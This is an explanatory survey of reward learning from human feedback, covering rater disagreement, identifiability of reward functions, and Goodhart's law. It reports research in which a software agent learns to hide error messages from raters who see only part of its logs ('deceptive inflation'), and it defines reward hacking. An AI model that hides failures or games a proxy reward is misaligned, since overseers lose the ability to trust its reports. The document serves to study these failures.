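The method makes two weak assumptions. The first is that a rater's second answer is independent of the first, apart from their lasting preferences, so people who remember and repeat their earlier answer would seem to have firm preferences. The second is that people with no preference are equally likely to pick either answer when forced to choose. If they tend to pick the longer one, ordinary comparisons become even harder to interpret. In simulations with up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 chances to decline per question, only using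 both reliably showed whether to average out the noise, personalise or ask further. The formal guarantee requires far more data, about 15,000 repeated pairs to classify a single question with 95 percent confidence when the quantities lie 0.1 from the decision thresholds.

Low error on held-out comparisons doesn't rule out a conflict either. *Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a simulation in which two subgroups had opposing preferences over five attributes. The pooled model learned weights close to zero, as if nobody cared about any of the attributes. Its mean squared error was 0.008 for the whole population, but 0.06 to 0.07 within the subgroups. The paper proposes that researchers who claim to serve diverse users disclose the make-up of their subgroups, report results within each one, and state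 how much the data leave undetermined and how far their conclusions depend on the assumed mixture.

### Asking for more than a pairwise verdict

Asking raters to compare three answers instead of two can recover some of the information that pairwise comparisons lose. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes each rater by a set of weights on features of an answer, such as relevance and style. If half the raters have exactly the opposite weights from the other half, their preferences cancel out and every possible pair splits 50–50.

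Suppose half the raters value three answers at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half value them at −2, 0 and 2. Votes between any two answers split evenly, just as they would if all the raters were indifferent. If each rater instead picks the best of the three, the middle answer gets 12 percent of the votes and each of the others gets 44 percent, under the extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to three options. Indifferent raters would give each answer a third of the votes.

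Chidambaram and colleagues use a proof from econometrics to show that such choices identify the whole distribution of weights, even if each rater makes only one choice. The proof requires an unlimited number of raters, a score that is a weighted sum of known features, and answers that vary enough along every feature. It also requires raters' preferences to be unrelated to the prompts and answers they see. That is doubtful when people judge answers to their own questions, since a student who asks about grants probably needs one. Developers already collect some data of this kind, such as the rankings used to train InstructGPT, but splitting the rankings into separate pairs for a Bradley-Terry model discards the information that a third option adds.

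In practice, moving from two options to three gave a modest gain. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated raters with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and used an algorithm that sorts raters into types and trains a model for each. With the third option, accuracy for the opposed personalities rose from 51.5 and 55.0 percent to 58.4 percent for both, while accuracy for the third personality fell from 65.1 to 63.4 percent. Models trained with the true types known reached between 71 and 77 percent. The alternative is to collect many varied comparisons from each person, but the number needed grows with the number of features, which would be very large for a realistic reward model.

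Shirali and colleagues studied what developers could learn by recording who gave each judgement. They focused on methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. If the data include pairs of judgements by the same person, a developer can estimate how much raters differ and partly correct for it. If raters of every type judge every pair, a method can be consistent, meaning that with unlimited data it finds the policy with the best average value. The trick is to use only unanimous verdicts. If each type $u$ chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula and values $A$ above $B$ by $d_u$, then

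$$\frac{P(\text{all types prefer } A)}{P(\text{all types prefer } B)} = \prod_u e^{d_u} = e^{\sum_u d_u}$$

so unanimous verdicts depend on the sum of the differences, and therefore on their average.

In the grant example, a representative panel has four richer students, who each value the grant information 1 point below the other content, and one poorer student, who values it 9 points above. The sum is 5, so unanimous panels favour the grant information by about 148 to 1, but only about one panel in 190 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three types, any consistent method of this kind must discard every pair on which the types disagree. Developers can avoid discarding these pairs by training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the scores, but they need to know the groups and pay for the extra models.

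The calculation also assumes that people choose more predictably when they have more at stake. A 9-point difference means that the poorer student picks the other content about once in 8,000 tries. If that student misjudged the options one time in ten, the difference inferred from the choices would be 2.2 points, the sum would be negative, and unanimous panels would favour the other content. The grant could matter a great deal and still have little effect on people's choices, like the rarely noticed drug dose in the previous section.

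### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed a remedy that works with ordinary, anonymous comparisons. In distributional preference learning, the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. One version predicts a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer, and training adjusts them to fit

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\big((m_a - m_b)/\sigma_{ab}\big), \qquad \sigma_{ab}^2 = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2$$

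where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma_{ab}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores. Another version predicts probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores. A wide spread marks an answer on which hidden context may matter. For a whole dataset, the measure $r^2$ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers; the rest comes from the spread within each answer.

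They tested both versions on the HH-RLHF data. For the mean-and-deviation version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 on the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 on the two combined. The lower combined value shows that the model detected the mixture without labels. They then took 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe and one harmful answer, and they counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher.

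| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten-score version, combined data, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten-score version, combined data, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread of scores did not help by itself, since ranking answers by their average score favored harmful ones more often than the ordinary model did. The improvement came from ranking them by a cautious score, set so that the model predicts only a 1 percent chance of a lower one. If a safe answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a harmful answer has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, their cautious scores are about −0.2 and −2.0, so the safe answer ranks higher because people disagree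 less about it.

In the original data, most harmful requests came from the harmlessness part, so the reward model could tell from the prompt which standard to apply. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard, which made the conflict sharper. The result shows that the method can detect a strong hidden conflict, but gives little idea of how much it would help with an ordinary dataset. The researchers tested only the reward models' preferences and did not train a chatbot using them.

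Because the comparisons are anonymous, the method also cannot distinguish a wide spread caused by groups with opposing preferences from one caused by people who choose erratically. The formula treats the scores of the two answers as independent even though the same rater judged both. Caution can also be the wrong response. In the grant example, most users value the information at 0 and a few value it at 10, so a cautious score would put it even further behind content that everyone values at 1.

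### The case for a single score

Pooling everyone's judgements is often harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary training ranks options by their average value if the variation caused by hidden context is independent across options and has the same distribution for each, under mild conditions on that distribution's shape. Random mistakes may meet these conditions. The grant case doesn't, because opinions vary widely about the grant information and not at all about the other content.

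Even when raters really disagree, a reward model may make few errors. Shirali and colleagues simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length texts and trained reward models on their pooled judgements. The ordinary model matched the average value in 89.6 percent of test cases, compared with 93.9 percent for a model trained only on unanimous judgements. The second model had the advantage of more data, because the researchers kept drawing simulated judgements on each pair until all three types of user agreed.

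Average value is arguably the wrong target. An option's Borda count equals the average, over raters, of the share of options that each rater ranks below it. Everyone's ranking therefore has the same weight, however strongly they feel. This hurts the poorer students, but it also stops a small group with extreme preferences from outweighing everyone else, an outcome that Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be quite dangerous. Shirali and colleagues add that one broadly accepted answer may be preferable to a personal one for questions of truth or safety.

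For those who do want the best average, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much of it pooling can lose. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average value divided by the average value a method achieves, in the worst case. They let values run from 0 to 1 and assume that raters choose by the Bradley-Terry formula after multiplying the difference in value by a number $s$, so a larger $s$ means more consistent choices. With one comparison per rater, no method can guarantee a distortion below

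$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

which is 1.08 when $s$ is 1 and 2.53 when $s$ is 5. Consistent raters make the problem worse because their choices reveal less about how strongly they feel. Without a limit on drift from the starting model, ordinary training has a distortion that grows at least in proportion to $s$ and at most in proportion to $s^2$. With such a limit, its worst case grows exponentially. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no permitted rival beats on average, approaches the lower bound in both settings.

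These are worst cases, and Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) view ordinary training more favourably in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They analyse a version that caps the rewards, and focus on the mismatch between the answers raters compared and those the starting model tends to give. They conclude that ordinary training is a decent way to pursue average benefit. Nika Haghtalab worked on both papers.

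All these bounds assume that everyone gets the same policy. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the policy vary between groups that the system can identify, for example from a user's settings. A college chatbot with access to students' family income could show the grant information to those who need it and other content to the rest. Brodkey and colleagues tested the approach on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with a single policy. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, Gölz and colleagues' lower bound still applies.

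## What theory says about goals that fit the same feedback

Even one person with firm and consistent opinions can give feedback that fits several goals. The raters who watched the robot hand approved of what looked like grasping, but hovering looked the same. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the term feasible set for all the reward functions that fit the available feedback equally well. Each new judgement can shrink this set. A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of feedback if an unlimited amount of that feedback would rule out every other one.

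Suppose a rater ranks answer A above B and B above C. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit this ranking, but so do 100, 1 and 0. If raters instead follow the Bradley-Terry formula and choose A over B and B over C 73 percent of the time each, both gaps must be one point. The feasible set then contains only 2, 1 and 0 and any scores made by adding the same number to all three. For a chatbot that gives one answer at a time, training on any of these scores has the same effect.

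### Which differences matter

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, built a general test from this idea. They treat a kind of feedback as a function $f$ that turns a reward function into data, and the developer's purpose as a function $g$ that turns a reward function into a result, such as the best policy. The leftover ambiguity is harmless if, for all reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$,

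$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

In words, any two reward functions that would produce the same feedback must also lead to the same result.

They then worked out which changes to a reward function leave each kind of feedback the same. One such change, potential shaping, attaches a credit $\Phi(s)$ to every situation $s$:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

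Here $a$ is the action taken in situation $s$, $s'$ is the situation that follows, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Without discounting, this change is like giving a learner 10 points for entering a room and taking 10 away when it leaves or finishes the game there. The points cancel, so the best behaviour stays the same. A second change moves reward between chance outcomes. If an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, rewards of 5 and 5 have the same average as rewards of 10 and 0.

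| Unlimited feedback of this kind | What it leaves open | Enough to find the best behaviour in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
| Demonstrations by an expert who makes costly errors less often than cheap ones | Potential shaping, and moving reward between chance outcomes | Yes |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole runs | Potential shaping with equal credit at every starting point, and rewards for events that can't happen | Yes |
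| Exact comparisons of whole runs | At least the above and the overall scale, sometimes more | Not always |

Economists who infer people's motives from their choices face the same ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with the result about potential shaping for demonstrations by an imperfect expert.

### How errors reveal the size of a preference

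Raters who make mistakes can provide more information than raters who never do. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, gives an example of what error-free comparisons miss. A safe action always earns 0, while a risky action is equally likely to lead to a win or to a loss of 10. With a win worth 11, the risky action gains half a point on average, and with a win worth 9, it loses half a point. In both cases, a rater who compares the results without error ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, so the ranking can't show whether the learner should take the risk.

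Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the rate of error depends on the size of the preference. If all the rewards are divided by ten, the loss is 1 and the win is either 1.1 or 0.9. Raters choose the win over the safe result 75 percent of the time if the win is 1.1 and 71 percent if it is 0.9. About 500 comparisons would put these rates two standard errors apart. With the original rewards, raters would choose wrongly about once in 60,000 comparisons for the larger win and once in 8,000 for the smaller, so developers would need far more data to tell the two cases apart.

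Skalse and colleagues stress that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. If raters pressed the wrong key one time in ten, regardless of what they were comparing, their errors would carry no information about how strong their preferences were. The formula also leads to wrong conclusions about preferences when mistakes come from ignorance, as with the wrong drug dose in an earlier section.

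Some reward models predict a spread of scores for each answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that pairwise comparisons can't determine both the average score and the spread. For example, multiplying every average and standard deviation by ten leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The paper solves this by also asking whether each answer meets two fixed standards. If the standards are scores of 0 and 1, and an answer meets the first 84 percent of the time and the second 50 percent, its average and standard deviation must both be 1.

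### A reward that works only where it was learned

The reassuring entries in the table apply only when the learner stays in the environment where people gave their feedback. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that succeeds 90 percent of the time in training and otherwise ends in a crash. The true reward is 10 for a success and −50 for a crash, so the shortcut is worth 4 on average. Rewards of 0 for a success and 40 for a crash also average 4, so an expert's choices in training fit both pairs equally well. On icy roads, where half the attempts end in a crash, the true average falls to −20, but the false pair averages 20. A robot that had learned the false pair would seek out the shortcut.

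For any average on ice, however negative or positive, some other false pair fits the training data and gives that average. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any function $\mathcal{L}(s,a)$, some reward function fits the training feedback perfectly but has an average reward of exactly $\mathcal{L}(s,a)$ for every action whose outcome probabilities differ in the new environment. The training feedback therefore places essentially no constraint on the learned reward wherever the environment has changed.

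The theorem applies to feedback, such as demonstrations, that depends only on how good each action is on average. It also requires a reward that depends on the outcome as well as the action. Comparisons of whole runs avoid this failure because raters can compare a successful delivery directly with a crash. They still don't determine the rewards for events that could not happen in training.

Watching the expert on icy roads as well would show that the pair is false, since the expert would avoid the shortcut there. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of feedback with different gaps always leaves less ambiguity than either alone. But most kinds of feedback have similar gaps within a single environment, so they suggest collecting data from several environments.

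Lazzati and Metelli object that this framework gives only a yes-or-no answer, so a feasible set can fail the test even if its members lead to almost equally good behaviour. They instead calculate the most a developer could lose, which also lets the developer choose with the worst plausible reward in mind.

For language models, the gaps come mostly from answers that nobody compared. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that comparisons identify differences in reward only within the range of answers they cover. For other answers, the reward model has to extrapolate from features of the compared answers, such as accuracy or length.

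### When accuracy and length go together

Suppose developers collect 1,000 comparisons, and in 970 of them the more accurate answer is also the longer one. Preferring accuracy and preferring length lead to the same choices in those 970. Developers can distinguish the two goals only by using the other 30, in which the more accurate answer is shorter.

Let $p$ be the chance that a rater picks the answer that better fits their goal. On each of the 30 pairs, picking the accurate answer multiplies the odds in favour of accuracy as the goal by $p/(1-p)$, and picking the longer answer divides them by the same number. If accuracy really is the goal, the average change in the log-odds per pair is

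$$p \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - (1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = (2p-1)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When $p$ is 70 percent, this is 0.34 per pair and 10.2 over the 30 pairs, so the evidence typically favours accuracy by about 26,000 to 1. When $p$ is 55 percent, it is 0.02 per pair and 0.6 over the 30 pairs, so the odds are typically less than 2 to 1.

| Chance of picking the answer that fits the goal | Typical odds for the right goal | Chance that the 30 pairs favour the wrong goal |
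|---|---|---|
| 70% | 26,000 to 1 | Less than 1% |
| 55% | 1.8 to 1 | About 23% |

At 55 percent, developers would need about 500 informative pairs to get as much evidence as they would at 70 percent. If these pairs still made up 3 percent of the data, developers would have to collect about 17,000 comparisons in all. They would need far fewer comparisons if they chose pairs in which accuracy and length conflict.

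This calculation assumes that raters care about only one of the two qualities and that developers know which two to consider. An ordinary reward model has to find the relevant features itself, and it can predict the raters' choices almost as well from length as from accuracy. Experiments have measured a bias toward length in reward models.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give completeness and conciseness as a natural example of features that are hard to separate, since complete answers are seldom short. They tested the problem on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of graded chatbot answers. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction following, and varied the correlation between the two in the training data. With a training correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole, the reward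 model chose correctly on 67.8 percent of new pairs with the same correlation, but on only 59.7 percent of pairs with a negative correlation. When the two qualities were uncorrelated in training, accuracy still fell from 69.3 to 64.5 percent on negatively correlated pairs, so the training correlation explains only part of the drop.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this a statistical failure, because enough data would eventually reveal the right reward. If all 1,000 pairs had matched accuracy with length, no amount of similar data would have helped. The researchers came close to this situation when they used the HH-RLHF comparisons to train reward models to apply either of two standards, helpfulness or harmlessness. In one version of the training data, the standard always matched the type of request. All three models they tried then scored below 55 percent when applying a standard to the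 other type of request. Including some mismatched examples in training improved the results.

### What people want and how they err

So far, the raters' errors have followed a known rule. If the rule is unknown, a rater who keeps choosing long, inaccurate answers may want accuracy and mistake length for it, or may simply want long answers. Someone who wants short answers but always picks the wrong one would make the same choices.

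*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which represents how the person turns wants into actions, including any mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour $\pi = p(R)$. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. Observation therefore can't rule out any reward function, even if the observer can predict everything the person will do.

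Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. By this measure, some absurd explanations are very simple. One is that the person wants only to do whatever they do, and does it perfectly. Describing this takes little more than describing the behaviour itself. A realistic account would have to specify every human bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Another absurd explanation reverses both the planner and the reward function of the true account, so that the person has the opposite goals but always plans to achieve the reverse of them. The two reversals cancel out, leaving the predicted behaviour unchanged, and describing them takes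 only a few extra instructions.

Choosing the wrong explanation could lead to a very large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an AI system does, some reward function would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

The argument about realistic accounts is weaker than the rest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. Human motives may be complicated, but so may the shortest program that produces human behaviour, and that program might contain the true motives. A similar argument would also cast doubt on using simplicity in physics, where "these events happen" is a law that fits every observation. These objections don't rule out the reversed account, which is about as simple as the true one, however complicated the true one is.

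One modest assumption does remove it: people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that such assumptions are the way to make progress. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake and can't come from observation alone. People constantly judge each other's motives and often agree, which suggests that they already share many of these assumptions.

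The Bradley-Terry formula is an assumption of this kind. It rules out the reversed account, but it also treats any consistent mistake as a preference. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a choice as depending on the difference in value between two options, how much attention the rater pays to that difference, and a default leaning unrelated to value. If raters choose A over B 70 percent of the time, the log-odds are 0.85. They might be paying full attention to a difference of 0.85, or a tenth of full attention to a difference of 8.5. They might also be paying no attention and choosing A from habit, in which case B could be far better. The paper proves that neither more comparisons nor a larger reward model can separate these explanations without further restrictions.

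An observer can still learn part of what people want under weaker assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers people who are still discovering their preferences, such as a film viewer trying out genres. If the observer assumes only that the viewer's average loss from bad choices shrinks toward zero, the observer can learn which option is best but not how much better it is. Learning how much better requires a stronger assumption, such as that the viewer's choices come to follow a known formula in which larger mistakes are rarer.

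Any such assumption will be partly wrong, so developers need to know how much small errors in it matter. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* calls this question crucial and argues that developers should trust only methods that are reasonably robust to such errors.

### Judging results or decisions

When raters compare short clips of behaviour, developers also have to assume what the raters are judging. The usual assumption is the return, which is the total reward earned during the clip. Knox and colleagues propose regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour in the clip fell short of the best available. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

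$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $V^*(s)$ is the most reward that anyone could still earn from situation $s$.

Knox and colleagues give an example with two clips. In the first, a car speeds toward a brick wall but hasn't yet hit it. In the second, a car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. Suppose the reward is −5 for the scrape and −100 for the coming crash. The first clip has a return of 0 and the second a return of −5, so a rater who judges by return prefers the first. But the first clip has a regret of 100, because the driver has given up a safe position. The second has a regret of 0, because the driver did as well as possible. Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the second clip.

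They prove that if raters judge by regret, unlimited comparisons identify the best behaviour even if the raters make no random errors. In the gamble described earlier, a win worth 11 makes the risky action the right decision, so these raters prefer it to the safe action even when it ends in a loss. If the win is worth 9, they prefer the safe action even when the risky one ends in a win, so in both cases their preferences show which action is better. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that this property remains one of the regret model's attractions.

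Judgements by return can fail to identify the best behaviour even when raters do make Bradley-Terry errors. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless when a chatbot gives a single answer, but it can reverse the goal of a longer task. Suppose a learner loses one point for each step until it reaches an exit. If it earned one point per step instead, comparisons between clips of equal length would be the same, but its best strategy would be never to leave. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem in their results for clips by letting raters compare clips of different lengths, including one step with an empty clip. When every clip is one step long, as is usual for language models, comparisons under the return model also leave the discount factor undetermined.

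Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by teaching 50 people the payoffs of a delivery game, then collecting 1,812 of their preferences between clips of it. The average prediction error, measured by cross-entropy, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for return and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model therefore typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 57 percent, against 54 percent for the return model. With plenty of data, both models led to near-optimal play, but with little data the regret model did so more often. The regret model assumes that raters can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which becomes less plausible as tasks go beyond their expertise.

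### Raters who see only part of what happened

Both models assume that raters know what took place in the clip. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse raters who see only part of it, form beliefs about the rest, and judge by the value they expect. If $O(\vec s)$ is what a rater sees when events $\vec s$ occur, standard training learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s\,'} B\big(\vec s\,' \mid O(\vec s)\big)\, G(\vec s\,')$$

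where $G$ is the true value of a sequence of events and $B$ is the probability that the rater gives to each possible sequence after seeing $O(\vec s)$. The learner is then rewarded for how good its behaviour looks.

In one example, a software agent can install a program and hide any error messages. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. A rater who sees no error message can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If the rater thinks a hidden failure has probability $h$, the expected value of a log with no error message is $-6h$. This is higher than −5 when $h$ is below 5/6, so the agent learns to hide errors unless the rater is very suspicious.

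Suspicion can cause the opposite problem. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message, and a suspicious rater assumes that the agent skipped the work. The agent then learns to produce a long log to prove that it succeeded, although the rater would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call hiding errors deceptive inflation. Neither term implies intent. Lang and colleagues prove that if the behaviour that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best behaviour doesn't look best, then the best-looking behaviour must show at least one of these faults compared with the truly best one. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

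One response is to take the raters' limited view into account when learning the reward. Lang and colleagues prove that even a learner that knows the raters' exact beliefs may be left with a large set of reward functions that fit the feedback. In the first example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. If raters think the two cases equally likely and value the log at 5, their judgements determine only the average value of the two cases. Each case might be worth 5, or success with errors hidden might be worth 105 and ordinary success −95. A learner that settled on the second pair of values would keep hiding errors.

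In four small tests with simulated raters, standard training never produced the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the raters' beliefs produced it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback had left the reward ambiguous. They prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values. Real raters are harder to model, since nobody forms a belief about every line of a log with thousands of entries. They suggest modelling only what raters expect about the features they care about, or combining many quick judgements of partial views with a few slow inspections of everything that happened.

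## What theory says about optimising an incomplete measure

Raters who judge answers by accuracy and clarity may never check whether an answer admits what its writer doesn't know. Their ratings can still be firm and consistent, so the reward model gets a clear signal and the policy learns quickly. But the policy earns no reward for candour, because the proxy it learns from leaves out that part of the intended target.

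The failure that can result from optimising an incomplete measure is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The law is commonly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gives the example of universities that turned away their most qualified applicants to appear more selective and improve their ratings.

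Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure can fail to serve the goal behind it. In the regressional form, a high score is partly luck, so the top-scoring answer out of a hundred is usually not as good as its score suggests. In the extremal form, a pattern that holds in ordinary cases fails in unusual ones. A two-page answer may be more complete than a one-page answer, but few readers want two hundred pages. In the causal form, raising the measure does nothing for the goal. Experts cite many sources, but adding citations to an answer doesn't make its writer an expert. In the adversarial form, other people exploit the measure for their own ends, as website owners do when they fill pages with search terms to raise their ranking.

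### An attribute that earns nothing

Leaving an attribute out of a measure is especially harmful when it competes for resources with the attributes that are measured. Suppose a policy has 10 units of effort to split among accuracy, clarity and candour. The true value of an answer is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit spent on an attribute adds less than the one before. The proxy is the same sum without candour.

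| Accuracy, clarity, candour | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 6 | 2.83 | 5.28 |
| 3, 3, 4 | 3.46 | 5.46 |
| 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 | 3.65 | 5.48 |
| 4, 4, 2 | 4.00 | 5.41 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 1 | 4.24 | 5.24 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

The proxy rises throughout the table, while the true value rises a little and then falls. In the first row, moving a small amount of effort away from candour loses 0.20 per unit and gains 0.35 elsewhere. By the fifth row, the same move loses 0.50 and gains only 0.24, but the proxy still includes only the gain. Most of the loss comes as the last unit of candour disappears. A developer who checked true value in the first three rows would have concluded that the proxy was working well.

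Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. They describe the state of the world, $s$, by a list of attributes that people want more of. Each attribute $k$ has a lowest possible value $b_k$. The attributes draw on shared resources, so raising any one of them always uses some up. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and always rises when one of those rises. If optimisation settles at a state $s^*$ where the proxy is as high as it can be, then

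$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every omitted attribute } k$$

To prove this, suppose some omitted attribute $k$ were above its minimum at $s^*$. Reducing it slightly would free some resources without lowering the proxy, and using them to increase an attribute $j$ that the proxy counts would raise the proxy. The new state would be $s^* - \varepsilon e_k + \delta e_j$, where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small amounts and $e_k$ and $e_j$ stand for one unit of each attribute. This state would have a higher proxy score, so $s^*$ could not have been the maximum.

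The theorem depends on both assumptions. If raters stopped giving credit for accuracy and clarity above 3 units each, the policy would have no reason to push candour below 4. The resource assumption also excludes attributes that help each other. For example, a policy that tracks its own doubts might make fewer mistakes, in which case cutting candour would make accuracy harder to achieve. The theorem therefore applies to a language model only if the qualities that raters overlook compete with the ones they reward.

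### When the loss outweighs the gain

Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum can still improve the overall outcome. If the policy had started at (0.5, 0.5, 9), with a true value of 4.41, the final split of (5, 5, 0) would have been a slight improvement.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore looked for conditions that guarantee harm. They proved that full optimisation pushes true value below any given level if two conditions hold. First, a large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns like those in the example help to produce the first condition. In one of their illustrations, a content recommender affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users have limited attention,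 and the designers reward only two of the four attributes. Whichever two they choose, the system eventually leaves people worse off than at the start.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) raises two objections to this pair of conditions. First, attributes often can't fall far enough to meet them; candour, for example, can't go below zero. Second, the conditions exclude any measure of value with a lower bound, although optimising a proxy can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Together with the theorem about omitted attributes, this condition implies that fully optimising the proxy leaves things worse than they were at the start.

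In the effort example, the best answer without candour is worth 4.47, so Actual Balance holds for a policy that starts at 5.28 but not for one that starts at 4.41. Neth also measures the loss against the best achievable result, which here is 5.48, or about 1.0 more than the best answer without candour. Measuring candour would therefore be worthwhile if the resources needed were worth less than that in the same units.

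In theory, people can avoid the loss by changing the proxy as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some further assumptions, a person can reach the best state by always rewarding the attributes that currently matter most and least per unit of resources, while the learner leaves the others alone. From (2, 2, 6), the person might first reward accuracy and candour, which leads to (4, 2, 4), and then accuracy and clarity, which leads to (3, 3, 4). Repeating this brings the split ever closer to equal. Neth replies that the method requires people to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and that people use proxies because they can't do this. For example, raters who never thought of candour would not know when to start rewarding it.

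These results describe where optimisation ends but not how long it takes to get there, and a real training run may stop at any point along the way. Experiments with known goals have measured the same rise and fall.

### Defining a hackable reward

Skalse and colleagues set out to define when a proxy is safe to optimise at all. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

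$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ are the average total rewards that policy $\pi$ earns under the two functions. If one function is the proxy and the other is the true reward, switching from one of these policies to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the two functions are unhackable.

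"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse plan above a better one. Small changes in the true values can also matter. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 points together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

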